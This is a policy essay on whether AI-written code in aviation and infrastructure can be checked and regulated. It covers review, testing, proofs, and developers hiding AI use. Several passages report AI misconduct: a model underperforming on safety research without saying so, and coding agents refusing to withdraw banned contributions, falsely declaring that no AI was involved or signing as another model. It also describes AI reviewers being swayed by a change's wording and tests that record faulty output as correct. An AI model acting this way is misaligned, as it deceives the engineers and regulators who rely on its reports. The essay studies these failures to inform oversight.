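Regulators most need a study that gives the same requirements to two groups of qualified engineers, one with AI assistants and one without, and puts both groups' code through the same certification process. Independent reviewers who didn't know which group wrote which code would record each error, its type, and the stage at which it was found. Existing studies each do part of this. Shafique and colleagues compared programs that do the same job, but the programs didn't go through certification. AUMOVIO had production code with requirements attached, but counted only patterns in the text. Ron and colleagues used a demanding specification and an objective test of behaviour, but their human programmers were students in the 1980s.

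Such a study wouldn't have to be enormous. If 2% of human-written functions and 4% of AI-written ones contained a requirement error before review, a trial would need about 1,100 functions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AUMOVIO's dataset already contains more than 6,000 functions with their documentation, so one large supplier could probably assemble the material for a first version. Errors that survive the whole process would be much rarer and would take far more code to count, which is a good reason to measure separately how many errors each check catches.

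## Whether review, testing and proof catch those errors

If the checks on a program work independently of one another, the number of errors that reach the field is a simple product:

errors in service = errors introduced × share missed by review × share missed by tests × share missed by trials

In an example with invented figures, a person or an AI assistant makes 1,000 errors in writing a large program. Review misses 20% of the errors, tests miss 10% of those, and trials on a test rig miss half of what is left, so ten errors reach service. Together the checks catch 99% of the errors, although the best single check catches only 90% of those that reach it.

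Now suppose that the same assistant writes both the code and the tests. Of its 1,000 errors, 300 are misread requirements, such as taking "above 250 knots" to mean "at or above", and it repeats every misreading in its tests. The tests catch none of those 300 but work as well as before on the other 700.

| Errors left | Tests independent of the author | Tests that repeat the author's misreadings |
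|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After review | 200 | 200 |
| After tests | 20 | 74 |
| After trials | 10 | 37 |

The number of errors in service almost quadruples, although the assistant made no extra errors and the team skipped no check. An assistant that made half as many errors would still leave about 19 in service, nearly twice as many as the more error-prone author whose code was tested independently. A regulator could therefore confirm that AI makes fewer errors than people and that the team carried out every required check, and still end up with software that has more errors in service.

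Multiplying the miss rates of review and testing probably gives too optimistic a result for all-human projects as well. Some errors are hard for anybody to notice, and those are the ones that survive review, so the errors left for testing are harder to catch than the ones used to measure its 10% miss rate.

### How people review AI-written code

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey in which about 65% of code reviewers initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, 24% trusted both equally and 11% trusted the AI-written ones more. Experience in programming or reviewing didn't predict the size of the gap in trust, and reviewers who had seen more AI-written pull requests were only slightly less wary of them.

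Suspicion of AI-generated code helps only if it changes how people read the code. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* with 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, who each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code before October 2021, but some passages were labelled as the output of a fictional AI tool and shown with the supposed prompt. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a given passage with a label and others saw it without one.

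An eye tracker recorded how long each person's gaze rested on the code and how far it jumped between rests. Short jumps indicate close reading and long ones indicate skimming. Participants spent longer on labelled code, including 15 seconds (60%) longer on one 25-line passage, but the length of their jumps didn't change. Many said they had read the AI code more thoroughly, but the eye tracker showed only that they had looked at it for longer.

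The extra time may still have been useful, since an earlier eye-tracking study cited by Khojah and colleagues found that people who look longer at faulty lines find more faults. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files, but they told participants that they wouldn't assess their performance. They didn't count how many faults participants found, which would have been the most useful result for a regulator.

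The interviews showed that trust affects what reviewers look for. Twelve of the 32 interviewees changed their criteria for labelled code. Those who trusted AI tended to look for untidy style, while those who distrusted it looked for faulty logic. One test manager trusted AI code more than human code and paid little attention to the labelled passages unless there was time to spare. DO-178C gives reviewers less discretion than they have with class B medical software, because its objectives specify what a review must establish.

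Seven participants treated the prompt as a requirement and checked the code against it. This is reasonable in ordinary software, but it could mislead a reviewer of the elevator program. If the programmer misread the requirement and typed "limit the elevators at or above 250 knots", code that matches the prompt will not meet the requirement. The reviewer has to compare the code with the approved requirement, and it is better to check the prompt as well.

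Khojah and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written the change. If the same assistant also wrote the tests, those reviewers would be relying on the check most likely to contain the same mistakes as the code.

Fatigue is harder to study in a ten-minute review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collects what practitioners write about it. One found reading AI code for a few hours more draining than writing code for twice as long. Another said code was arriving 10 to 25 times faster, without a matching increase in the capacity to review it. A third predicted that overloaded teams would have to add an automated first pass or accept that human review "becomes performative". These are opinions, and people who are unhappy with code review may well be more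 likely to post about it.

The paper's more useful claim, drawn from these posts, is that scepticism makes reviews deeper and more effective but also slower. A sceptical reviewer therefore gets through less code while the assistant produces more.

Some developers would stop reading AI-generated code altogether. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) quotes the programming author Robert C. Martin, who wrote in July 2026 that he read none of his agents' code and relied on tests and other constraints. Martin has since backed away from part of that approach.

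### Checks that the developer controls

Most coding agents decide when to run a check. The AUMOVIO coding assistant has separate tools for generating, editing and verifying code, and the developer can run the verification tool on any code, whatever the agent decides. *Generation and Verification* gives two reasons for this design: a check that an agent can skip is unreliable, and the model that wrote the code is badly placed to judge whether it needs scrutiny.

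Nine AUMOVIO developers tried the assistant for two weeks on their own production work. The verification tool narrowly led the others, with four of ten votes to three each for generating and editing. Developers also ran the verification tool on code that people had written. Only one of the nine said that the assistant's output always conformed to the rules. These findings come from a survey of volunteers, since the researchers kept no logs of what the developers ran.

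The design is more persuasive than the trial because it returns control of the check to someone other than the code's author. But a developer in a hurry can skip the check as easily as an agent can, so a company would need to require it before accepting the code. The verification tool also only matches patterns in the text, so it can flag missing input validation but would pass a speed limit of 205 knots where the requirement says 250.

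Such a simple checker has the advantage of not sharing the model's misreadings. The paper warns of "correlated blind spots" when models from the same family write and check the code, and recommends logging prompts and model versions as a further safeguard.

A language model used as a reviewer is easier to mislead. *Generation and Verification* cites work by Mitropoulos and colleagues in which the wording that accompanied a code change swayed the verdict of AI security reviews. An attacker who could practise on a copy of the review system got past it in every case tested. An assistant that confidently describes its own faulty code might unintentionally influence an AI reviewer in the same way.

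There is less evidence on AI reviews of safety arguments. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The models found some real problems, but they also reported others that did not exist and gave advice too general to use. The study concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 performed best, and current models would probably do better.

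A capable reviewer might also fail for reasons other than lack of skill. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it.

### What test coverage measures

Structural coverage is the share of a program's structure that the tests exercise. DO-178C requires coverage of statements at Level C and adds coverage of decision outcomes at Level B. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

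Suppose the elevator program limits the command if the airspeed is above 250 knots or the airspeed data is invalid. Two tests with valid data, at 249 and 251 knots, produce both outcomes of the decision and satisfy Level B, although neither tries invalid data. MC/DC requires a third test, in which the airspeed reads 249 but the data is invalid and the limit must still apply. For a decision with ten conditions, MC/DC requires at least 11 tests, while testing every combination requires 1,024.

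Under DO-178C, engineers write the tests from the requirements and only then measure coverage. A gap in coverage means a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the program contains code nobody asked for, and the team has to find out which. Measuring coverage therefore checks the tests and requirements as much as the code.

Asking an AI assistant to "bring coverage up to 100%" defeats the purpose of measuring coverage. The assistant can find the lines that no test has reached, work out which inputs reach them, and use the program's current output as the expected result. This closes the gap without anyone learning why it was there. Coverage also can't reveal missing code. If the assistant never wrote a branch for invalid airspeed data, the tests can still reach 100% coverage.

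### Tests that repeat the code's mistakes

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often an AI's tests miss errors in its own code. They had five language models write solutions to three sets of Python exercises, ten per task, and kept only solutions that ran but gave wrong answers. They then discarded the easy cases, which failed more than half of the reference tests, and kept the hardest remaining fault for each task.

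The models wrote tests for this faulty code under different conditions. In one, the model continued the conversation in which it had supposedly just written the code. In another, it started a new conversation with only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

Tests that the five models wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, and tests they wrote from the description alone detected about 25%. Every model did better without the code. Asking the models to reason step by step or question their own tests didn't remove the difference. Average line coverage was between 95% and 99% in both conditions, so a coverage report could not have revealed the difference.

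Tests written from the task description alone were often less likely to reach the faulty behaviour than tests written with the code in view, but they checked it against the correct answer more often. Many of the tests written with the code in view ran the faulty lines and recorded the wrong answer as the expected one. Adding the task description to the code helped very little, apparently because the models relied on the code once they could see it. Even deliberately vague descriptions worked better than showing the model the code.

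These results are limited to short Python exercises and to models that were mostly small or inexpensive, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The experiment varied what the model could see but not which model wrote the tests, so it doesn't show how much a second model or a human tester would add.

Even with the code hidden, the tests caught only 25% of the faults, partly because Konstantinou and colleagues had selected difficult ones. In the calculation at the start of this section, a miss rate of 86% instead of 75% would raise the number of errors in service by about 15%. Hiding the code is worthwhile because it takes almost no effort, and it fits with DO-178C, which already bases tests on requirements. But other checks would still have to catch most faults like these.

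### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Having somebody else write the tests, or having several authors write the program and comparing the results, works less well than it should. The classic evidence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, which tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. That assumption makes majority voting attractive. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

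Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, wrote the missile-launch programs. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared every answer with the output of a reference program they had tested extensively.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

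Several of the students made equivalent mistakes at the same difficult points. For example, some compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer once the computer rounds the numbers. Working at separate universities didn't prevent this, because the problem itself was difficult at those points.

When Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI agents, the excess was only about fourfold, though the two sets of programs differed in number and quality, so the comparison doesn't show that AI agents' errors are more independent than people's. Neither experiment included tests. But a tester can misread an ambiguous sentence the same way the programmer did, just as a second programmer can, so some shared mistakes will survive even when a person tests the AI's work.

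Disagreement between versions is still useful evidence of a problem. If three agents write the elevator function from the same requirement and their programs give different answers at exactly 250 knots, at least one program is wrong or the requirement is unclear. An engineer can then correct the wording before anybody writes the final code. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the programs are correct, since all three agents may have made the same mistake.

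### Why a proof depends less on its author

A formal proof can cover inputs that no test will try. Suppose the elevator program must keep the command between −10 and +10 degrees whenever the airspeed is above 250 knots. The proof needs only two cases to cover all 18 billion billion combinations of airspeed and stick position. At 250 knots or below, the requirement does not apply. Above 250, the program replaces any command outside that range with ten degrees in the same direction, so the result is always within the limit.

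Proof assistants such as Rocq, Lean and Isabelle break an argument into elementary steps, and a small central program called the kernel checks each one. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, and an invalid proof can't be accepted unless the kernel itself has a fault. By contrast, an AI-written test can contain the wrong expected answer and still pass.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest demonstration so far. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that Claude proved the libraries make no memory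 errors on any input of up to 64 megabytes. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, too many to review by hand, but nobody needs to because the proof assistant Rocq checks them.

Claude worked on the machine instructions rather than the source code, so these proofs don't depend on the compiler having translated the program correctly. The researchers automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal statements of the properties to prove. The proofs show the absence of memory errors, which is valuable, but for most of the libraries they don't show that the output is right, and a pump's software could be free of memory errors and still deliver twice the prescribed dose.

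### Proofs about AI-written controllers

FORGE, the system behind *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, is closer to safety-critical work. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write Java controllers for a ground robot, an underwater vehicle's safety system and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. The controllers had between 23 and 81 requirements and ran to about 220 to 620 lines. FORGE works in a loop:

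1. The model writes Java from the requirements, using a restricted set of language features.
2. Ordinary programs, with no language model involved, translate the Java into three formal descriptions.
3. Three verifiers check different things: whether each change of state meets its conditions, whether the controller can get stuck, and whether every state has a way forward.
4. FORGE turns any failure into a correction request, and the model tries again.

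All 15 runs passed every verifier within two or three rounds of feedback. None of 30 single attempts without that feedback did so. Wei and colleagues then repeated the experiment but gave the model only compiler errors and similar feedback, not the verifiers' results. All 15 of those runs produced code that compiled and translated cleanly but failed at least one verifier. For this kind of software, therefore, the fact that a program compiles and looks well structured is poor evidence that its logic is sound.

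The verifiers also differed in what they caught. In the chemical detector, one controller had a final state with nothing in it, which two verifiers accepted and only Isabelle reported. Wei and colleagues also found that their early templates had given the verifiers trivial statements to prove, such as "true", which passed. They added an automatic audit for such empty proofs, and any regulator who accepts proofs as evidence should ask for something similar.

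FORGE has a weakness similar to that of tests. It derives most of the conditions it checks from the Java program, and its link back to the requirements detects missing functions but not incorrect ones. If the model misread the distance at which the robot should turn, the wrong distance would probably appear in the formal description too, and all three verifiers would accept it. Nobody has yet proved that the translation from Java preserves the program's meaning. Wei and colleagues describe the output as evidence for a human engineer to review.

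SPARK is a version of the Ada programming language in which engineers write conditions next to the code, and provers check that the code satisfies them. *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK* (Cramer and McIntyre, 2025) explores using SPARK to check AI-written code. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* advertises GNAT Foundry, a product that combines AI code generation with SPARK proofs and traceability to requirements.

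AdaCore, which has a commercial interest because it sells SPARK proof tools, argues that unit and regression tests aren't enough for critical code written by unpredictable models from ambiguous English. That is fair, but a proof doesn't remove the ambiguity, because somebody still has to turn the English into conditions to prove.

The company also advertises that GNAT Foundry "proves every line", and a buyer should ask what it proves about each line. SPARK teams choose how much to prove, from the absence of basic defects, through memory safety, to full agreement with a specification of what the function should do. Only proof of full agreement with the specification would catch a wrong speed limit.

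### Where proofs stop

The elevator property above is incomplete because it covers only speeds above 250 knots. A program that limits the command at exactly 250 knots, contrary to the requirement, still satisfies the property. So does a program that always holds the elevators at zero. A complete specification must also state that the command passes through unchanged at 250 knots or below.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) draw on their experience at Runtime Verification, a company that does formal verification for clients. They welcome AI-written proofs as an excellent way to find bugs, partly because formalising a program forces people to state their assumptions. But a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, the main difficulty becomes choosing what to prove.

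In the earlier example, most of the benefit of proof comes from writing the specification independently of the assistant. When the tests repeated the assistant's misreadings, 37 of the 1,000 errors reached service. Suppose proof eliminates 600 of the 700 errors that aren't misreadings, leaving 100 that concern timing or hardware. If the assistant also writes the specification and repeats its misreadings there, the number reaching service falls only to 31, because the tests were already catching most of what the proof removes. If an engineer writes the specification separately and shares one misreading in ten, the number falls to four.

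It would be sensible to put the human effort that AI saves elsewhere into the specification. A specification is usually much shorter than the code and far shorter than the proof, so a second engineer can review it line by line. The team can also use it to settle questions such as what happens when the airspeed sensor fails.

Other errors fall outside most proofs. A proof of the ten-degree limit doesn't cover timing, so the team still needs to analyze the longest running time. The proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as the model describes, so it wouldn't catch a specification that swaps a pin's "on" and "off".

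Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* lists the tasks that remained after AI-assisted work in SPARK: checking the compiler's output, validating the program as it runs and considering possible faults in the prover. Prover faults matter because SPARK and the Dafny verifier that FORGE uses both rely on large automatic provers, which are harder to trust than a small proof-checking kernel. SPARK can partly compensate, because engineers can run the proved conditions as checks during testing and see whether any fail on real inputs.

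Few programs are proved from end to end, so the boundary between the proved and unproved parts needs its own tests. For example, the proof for the elevator function may assume that the airspeed is a valid number between 0 and 600. An unproved sensor driver, perhaps also written by the assistant, may send 65,535 when the sensor is disconnected. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover how the function behaves on that input.

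A developer who relies on a prover to replace reviews or tests would normally have to qualify the prover, which in aviation means qualifying it as a criterion 2 or 3 tool. This is far easier than qualifying a language model, because a prover has one defined job and fixed rules determine whether its results are correct. The team would still have to verify whatever the proof doesn't cover.

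## Whether developers would hide their use of AI

A restriction on AI assistance makes software safer only if developers obey it. Opponents of a ban expect many developers to use AI secretly, which they consider worse than open use because nobody would know which code, tests or reviews need extra checking.

### What hidden use does to the checks

Suppose a ban covers the elevator program, and a programmer asks an AI assistant on a personal phone for the function that applies the ten-degree limit, then retypes the answer. An independent reviewer and the testers still compare the function with the requirement, so hiding the AI's role does little harm to those checks. But the team loses the record of AI-written code that a tiered rule would require, so if the model later proves faulty, nobody knows which functions to recheck.

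Hidden use does more damage in testing. If a tester secretly uses the programmer's AI assistant to write the tests, the two people appear to have worked independently, but the code and the tests may both rest on one model's reading of the requirement. In the earlier example with invented figures, tests that repeated the programmer's misreadings raised the number of errors in service from 10 to 37. A team that uses AI openly can see the overlap and have an engineer write the tests.

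Hidden use would also distort the evidence regulators would use to revise the rule. Investigators would record an assistant's mistakes as human ones, so AI would appear to cause no errors in critical code while human programmers appeared to be getting worse. A regulator who suspended AI-written Level A code until better evidence arrived would be collecting misleading evidence.

### What the surveys measured

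The survey closest to safety-critical work is Black Duck's 2025 poll of embedded-software teams, which the polling company Censuswide carried out, according to FutureCIO. Black Duck (2025) found that 89.3% of the organisations used AI assistants. A quarter prohibited them, but Black Duck reports that 75% of those with a ban "admit that developers are using them anyway", which is 18% or 19% of all the organisations.

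These figures are shares of organisations, not of developers, so a firm with 200 programmers counts as a rule-breaker if two of them consult a chatbot. Respondents could report only the use they knew about, so the survey misses any use that developers successfully hid. The headline figures cover all embedded software, from thermostats to flight controls.

If 89.3% of all organisations used assistants, and about 19% did so against their own rules, then roughly 94% of organisations without a ban used them, compared with 75% of those with one. This suggests that bans stopped AI use completely in perhaps a fifth of the firms that would otherwise have used it. Bans may also have reduced use in the firms that kept using AI despite a ban, but the survey didn't measure this.

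A larger study, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), covers workers in general. It surveyed 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to TechInformed. Melbourne Business School reports that more than 32,000 of them were workers, and that 58% of these used AI intentionally at work. Nearly half admitted to using it in ways that broke company policy, such as uploading sensitive information to public tools.

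The most quoted result, in HR Grapevine's *Just how widespread is covert AI usage at work?* (2025), is that 57% of employees conceal how they use AI. The figure probably refers only to employees who use AI, since otherwise nearly every user would be hiding it. It also includes people who pass off AI-written emails as their own, which breaks no rule in many offices. The figure comes from KPMG, which advises companies on managing AI and gains business if they worry about it.

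Both surveys show that workers often use AI against the rules or without telling anyone. Neither compares the same people before and after a ban, so they don't show how much of the concealment a ban causes.

### Bans and disclosure rules in open source

Open-source projects publish both their rules and every change to their code, so they are the closest thing to a natural experiment. Gentoo, a version of Linux, forbade AI-generated contributions in April 2024, and the operating system NetBSD and the emulator QEMU adopted similar rules by mid-2025. Such bans are unusual. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, examined 281 policies from popular projects and found that 14.9% forbade AI in code contributions, while 83.3% permitted or encouraged it. Almost half (48.8%) required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

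Compliance with a ban is hard to measure because contributors who break it have good reason to hide their use of AI. The motives for the bans also differ from a safety regulator's. *You can contribute if you* (2026) attributes the bans to the burden of reviewing poor contributions, doubts about copyright and ethical objections to AI.

Disclosure rules produce records of AI use that can be counted. Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, examined eight established scientific projects, all of which ask contributors to declare AI use when they submit a change. In the median project, 4.56% of pull requests in the first nine months of 2026 carried a declaration. The median was 0.43% across 11 quantum-computing projects, only three of which ask for declarations.

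Actual use is almost certainly far higher than disclosed use. Li and colleagues also report a survey of quantum software users in which 715 of the 917 people who answered the question used AI for quantum tasks, though some may only have used it to read papers. A few people can also account for most disclosures. In one project, a single maintainer wrote 1,107 of the 1,145 changes that disclosed AI.

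### The Linux kernel's nine-month rule

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is the best-documented case. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) reports that at a maintainers' meeting in late 2025, the developer Sasha Levin promised to write down a policy without committing to enforce it. From January 2026, the kernel's guidance asked contributors to label AI-assisted changes with an "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and the model.

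By 1 July, 706 changes in the coming Linux kernel release, about 5% of the total, carried the tag disclosing AI use. Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, gave that count on the developers' mailing list and wrote that developers should either enforce the disclosure rule seriously or drop it. In October the share reached about 10% of 18,533 changes, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Some contributors had never heard of the requirement, and others deliberately left the tag out. The maintainers removed the rule on 13 October.

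The tag counts understate disclosure a little, because maintainers sometimes deleted the tags. Kicinski (2026), who maintains the networking code, used a script to remove them, since he saw them as free advertising for AI companies. He also made the most damaging criticism of the rule: in his experience, inexperienced developers who trust the model's output most need to label their work but tend not to, out of shame or because they want full credit.

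Figures in *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) allow a rough test of this. (Beale notes that Claude wrote nearly all of the paper's text and did the analysis.) The table covers repairs to kernel code more than six months old. These repairs more than tripled between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, and developers declared AI use in almost none of the earlier ones. The last column divides the number of repairs with declared AI use by the increase in repairs.

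| Author of the repair | Oct–Dec 2025 | Jul–Sep 2026 | Declared AI, Jul–Sep 2026 | Declared, as a share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 1,500 | 2,888 | 783 | 56% |
| Occasional | 637 | 2,146 | 598 | 40% |
| First-time | 258 | 3,149 | 1,076 | 37% |
| All | 2,395 | 8,183 | 2,457 | 42% |

If contributors used AI on all of the extra repairs and on no others, they declared it about 42% of the time. The real rate could be higher, since some of the extra repairs may have involved no AI, or lower, since established developers probably also used AI on repairs they would have made anyway. The gap between 56% and 37% fits Kicinski's complaint, but is subject to the same uncertainty.

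Disclosing also had a cost. One kernel developer admitted that seeing the tag on a reasonable contribution caused ["unnecessary prejudice"](#) against it.

The same developer preferred to judge the person, whatever tool they used. Another kernel developer thought enforcement was impossible, because a contributor can deny using AI and nobody can prove otherwise. The rules would then penalize only honest contributors. A colleague replied that hiding AI use is also risky, since maintainers who catch a contributor deceiving them will trust that person's later work less.

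LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) reports that maintainers still want people to explain how they produced their changes, even though the tag was dropped. The explanation goes in the cover letter that accompanies a set of changes, but maintainers agreed that the permanent history needn't contain it. This works for a reviewer who reads the letter the same week, but it is much less useful to an investigator who wants to know, five years after an accident, which model wrote a function.

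### Concealment that nobody chose

A missing AI label doesn't always mean that someone meant to deceive, since some projects tell AI agents to leave their names out. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports that among projects whose instructions to agents cover commit messages (the notes attached to each saved change), 7.4% forbid crediting the AI and 3.5% require it.

Agents also break the rules without being asked. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), agents prepared contributions for projects that ban AI-written code. Even after the researchers quoted the ban and asked GPT-5.5 to withdraw, it kept its contribution in all 30 cases. Some agents ticked a box stating that no AI was involved, and GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes signed its work as Claude, another company's model. A provenance record therefore has to come from the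 logs of the program that runs the model, since the model's own account may be false.

### Can anyone recognise AI-written code?

Inspectors can't yet reliably tell by looking at code whether AI wrote it, so developers could hide their use of AI. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven detectors designed for AI-written prose and found that they performed poorly on code, which has a different structure.

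Detectors of AI-written code do poorly on code unlike their training data. *AICD Bench* (2026) contains two million samples from 77 models in nine programming languages. In its test where conditions differed from those in training, a simple statistical classifier outperformed the deep-learning detectors but still scored below random guessing. The detectors did especially poorly on code that mixed human and AI work, such as an assistant's draft edited by a programmer. AI use is probably even harder to detect in certified software, because strict coding standards make everyone's code look alike.

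Even a much better detector's results would be hard to act on. Suppose it recognised 90% of AI-written functions and wrongly flagged only 5% of human ones. In the earlier example of a program with 40 AI-written functions out of 900, it would flag 36 of the 40 and also 43 that people had written, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

### Records, audits and signatures

Defenders of a ban can reply that AI use is harder to hide in certified firms than in offices or volunteer projects. An avionics developer has to name its coding tools in a plan, record who changed each file and when, and give auditors access to the evidence. Named people sign for the results, and a false signature can end a career. The firm also controls its computers and can block AI services on its network. A determined programmer could still retype 40 lines from a phone, reading them in the process, but couldn't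 have an agent rewrite 300 files.

This is a good argument about the scale of hidden use. As an argument that people in certified industries don't falsify records, it is weaker:

- In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen's engine software recognised emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. The company had sold nearly half a million such diesel cars in the United States. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road.
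- In 2023, outside investigators found 174 irregularities in safety tests at the Japanese carmaker Daihatsu, the oldest from 1989. In some crash tests, a timer had set off the airbags in place of the car's own sensors. The investigators blamed extremely tight development schedules, and a whistleblower had exposed the first cases.
- In 2024, the FAA began investigating whether Boeing employees had recorded inspections on some 787 airliners that they had never carried out. Boeing had reported the problem itself after an employee spoke up.

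None of these cases involved AI, and three scandals don't show how common falsification is. But signatures and audits failed to stop it, in one case for decades. In each case, somebody measured the product or a colleague reported the problem. Nobody can tell by measuring a finished function whether an AI wrote it, so enforcing a ban on AI would depend heavily on colleagues' willingness to report its use.

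### What aviation learned from forgiving mistakes

Aviation has long experience of persuading people to report their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. A United crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of admitting errors to an agency that could punish them, so NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

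NASA removes the names from the reports and shares the lessons. The FAA normally waives the fine or suspension if a pilot who broke a rule files a report within ten days. The scheme has collected well over a million reports and given the industry warnings it would otherwise have missed. Its effect on the accident rate is hard to establish, because pilots choose what to report and many other things improved over the same period.

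A regulator could offer developers something similar. An engineer who admitted within ten days to having used an assistant would keep the job, and the team would recheck the function. But the FAA's waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations. That limit would suit a disclosure duty well, since forgetting to record an assistant's help is an ordinary oversight. Under a ban, though, almost any use of AI is deliberate, so the regulator would have to either forgive deliberate violations, which would weaken the ban, or give the people it most needs to hear from a reason to stay silent.

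### A model of the decision to hide

The choice between a ban, a tiered rule and a disclosure duty depends partly on how much a developer would gain under each by hiding AI use. Suppose an assistant saves a programmer 10 hours on a function, but the programmer suffers a penalty worth 200 hours of pay if the employer discovers the hidden use. If the chance of detection is 2%, the expected penalty is worth 4 hours of pay, which is less than the 10 hours saved.

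Under a ban, a programmer who obeys loses the whole 10 hours. Hiding pays whenever

time saved > chance of detection × penalty

Where the rule allows AI, an honest programmer keeps the time saved and pays only the cost of disclosure. Hiding then pays only if

cost of disclosure > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a plain disclosure duty takes half an hour for each function, and a tiered rule takes three hours because the programmer must also prepare to explain the code and arrange for someone else to check it. The table shows what a programmer who cared only about time and penalties would do.

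| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Ban | Tiered rule | Disclosure duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.4 hours | Hides | Hides | Hides |
| 1% | 2 hours | Hides | Hides | Discloses |
| 2% | 4 hours | Hides | Discloses | Discloses |
| 6% | 12 hours | Works without AI | Discloses | Discloses |

Detection has to reach 5% for the ban to work, 1.5% for the tiered rule and 0.25% for the disclosure duty. Where a tiered rule bars AI altogether, as the earlier illustration does by default for Level A code, it needs the same 5% as a ban.

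An auditor who picks 10 of the 900 functions and asks the programmers who wrote them to explain them has a 1.1% chance of picking any particular one. Even if every questioned programmer who had hidden AI use revealed it, that would sustain only the disclosure duty. The auditor would need to ask about 14 functions to sustain the tiered rule and 45 to sustain the ban. In theory, a higher penalty could substitute for more questioning, but colleagues may be less willing to report someone who would lose a career over it.

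Reducing the burden of disclosure is probably the easier course. Recording AI use takes almost no time if the employer supplies an assistant that logs its own work. Some of the burden is social, though, as the kernel developers' prejudice against work tagged as AI-assisted suggests. The software project Deno has a sensible rule, which Hora and colleagues quote. Deno doesn't penalize contributors for using AI, but its maintainers reject contributions if they suspect that somebody hid it.

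### When a leaky ban still beats open use

A ban that many people break may still be safer than a disclosure duty, because some people obey it. Suppose that 100 programmers would all use AI if it were allowed, that the time it would save them is spread evenly between 0 and 20 hours per function, and that the expected penalty for breaking a ban is as bad as losing 4 hours per function. A ban would stop the 20 programmers who would save less than 4 hours, and the other 80 would hide their use. Under a disclosure duty, all 100 would use AI openly.

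Suppose also that each programmer leaves one error in service when working without AI, 1.5 when using it openly and 2 when hiding it. These figures are invented too.

| Rule | Chance of detection | Programmers without AI | Open users | Hidden users | Errors in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | 2% | 0 | 100 | 0 | 150 |
| Ban | 2% | 20 | 0 | 80 | 180 |
| Ban | 5% | 50 | 0 | 50 | 150 |
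| Ban | 10% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

With these numbers, the ban leaves fewer errors than open use if the chance of detection is above 5%, and more if it is below.

The comparison also depends on the error rates. If hidden use left 1.6 errors instead of 2, the ban would lead to slightly fewer errors than the disclosure duty even at 2% detection, 148 against 150. That lower rate might be realistic for Level A code, which is independently reviewed and fully tested whether or not anyone admits to using AI. If openly used AI left no more errors than people do, the ban could at best match the disclosure duty, however good the detection.

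The model leaves out honesty. It predicts that kernel contributors, who faced almost no chance of detection and no formal penalty, would not use the tag, yet they declared AI in 2,457 repairs in one quarter. Engineers who sign for flight controls may well be more scrupulous. But their habits probably depend on whether they think a rule is sensible and whether their colleagues follow it, which is why Corbet thought a rule that everybody ignored was "less than useful".

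## Whether such rules would work in power, water and other infrastructure

A regulator must accept the software in a new type of aircraft before any airline can carry passengers in it, but a waterworks can usually change its control software without outside approval. An engineer who wants to change how the plant doses chlorine can edit the program on a laptop, load it into the controller and watch the gauges in one afternoon, even though a mistake could make a town ill. Local power networks, gas and telecoms work in much the same way, though individual safety devices may be certified.

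A tiered rule works in aviation because the developer must show evidence to someone who can reject it. In most infrastructure, regulators would have to attach the tiers to some other duty and find someone to inspect the results.

### How AI writes code for industrial controllers

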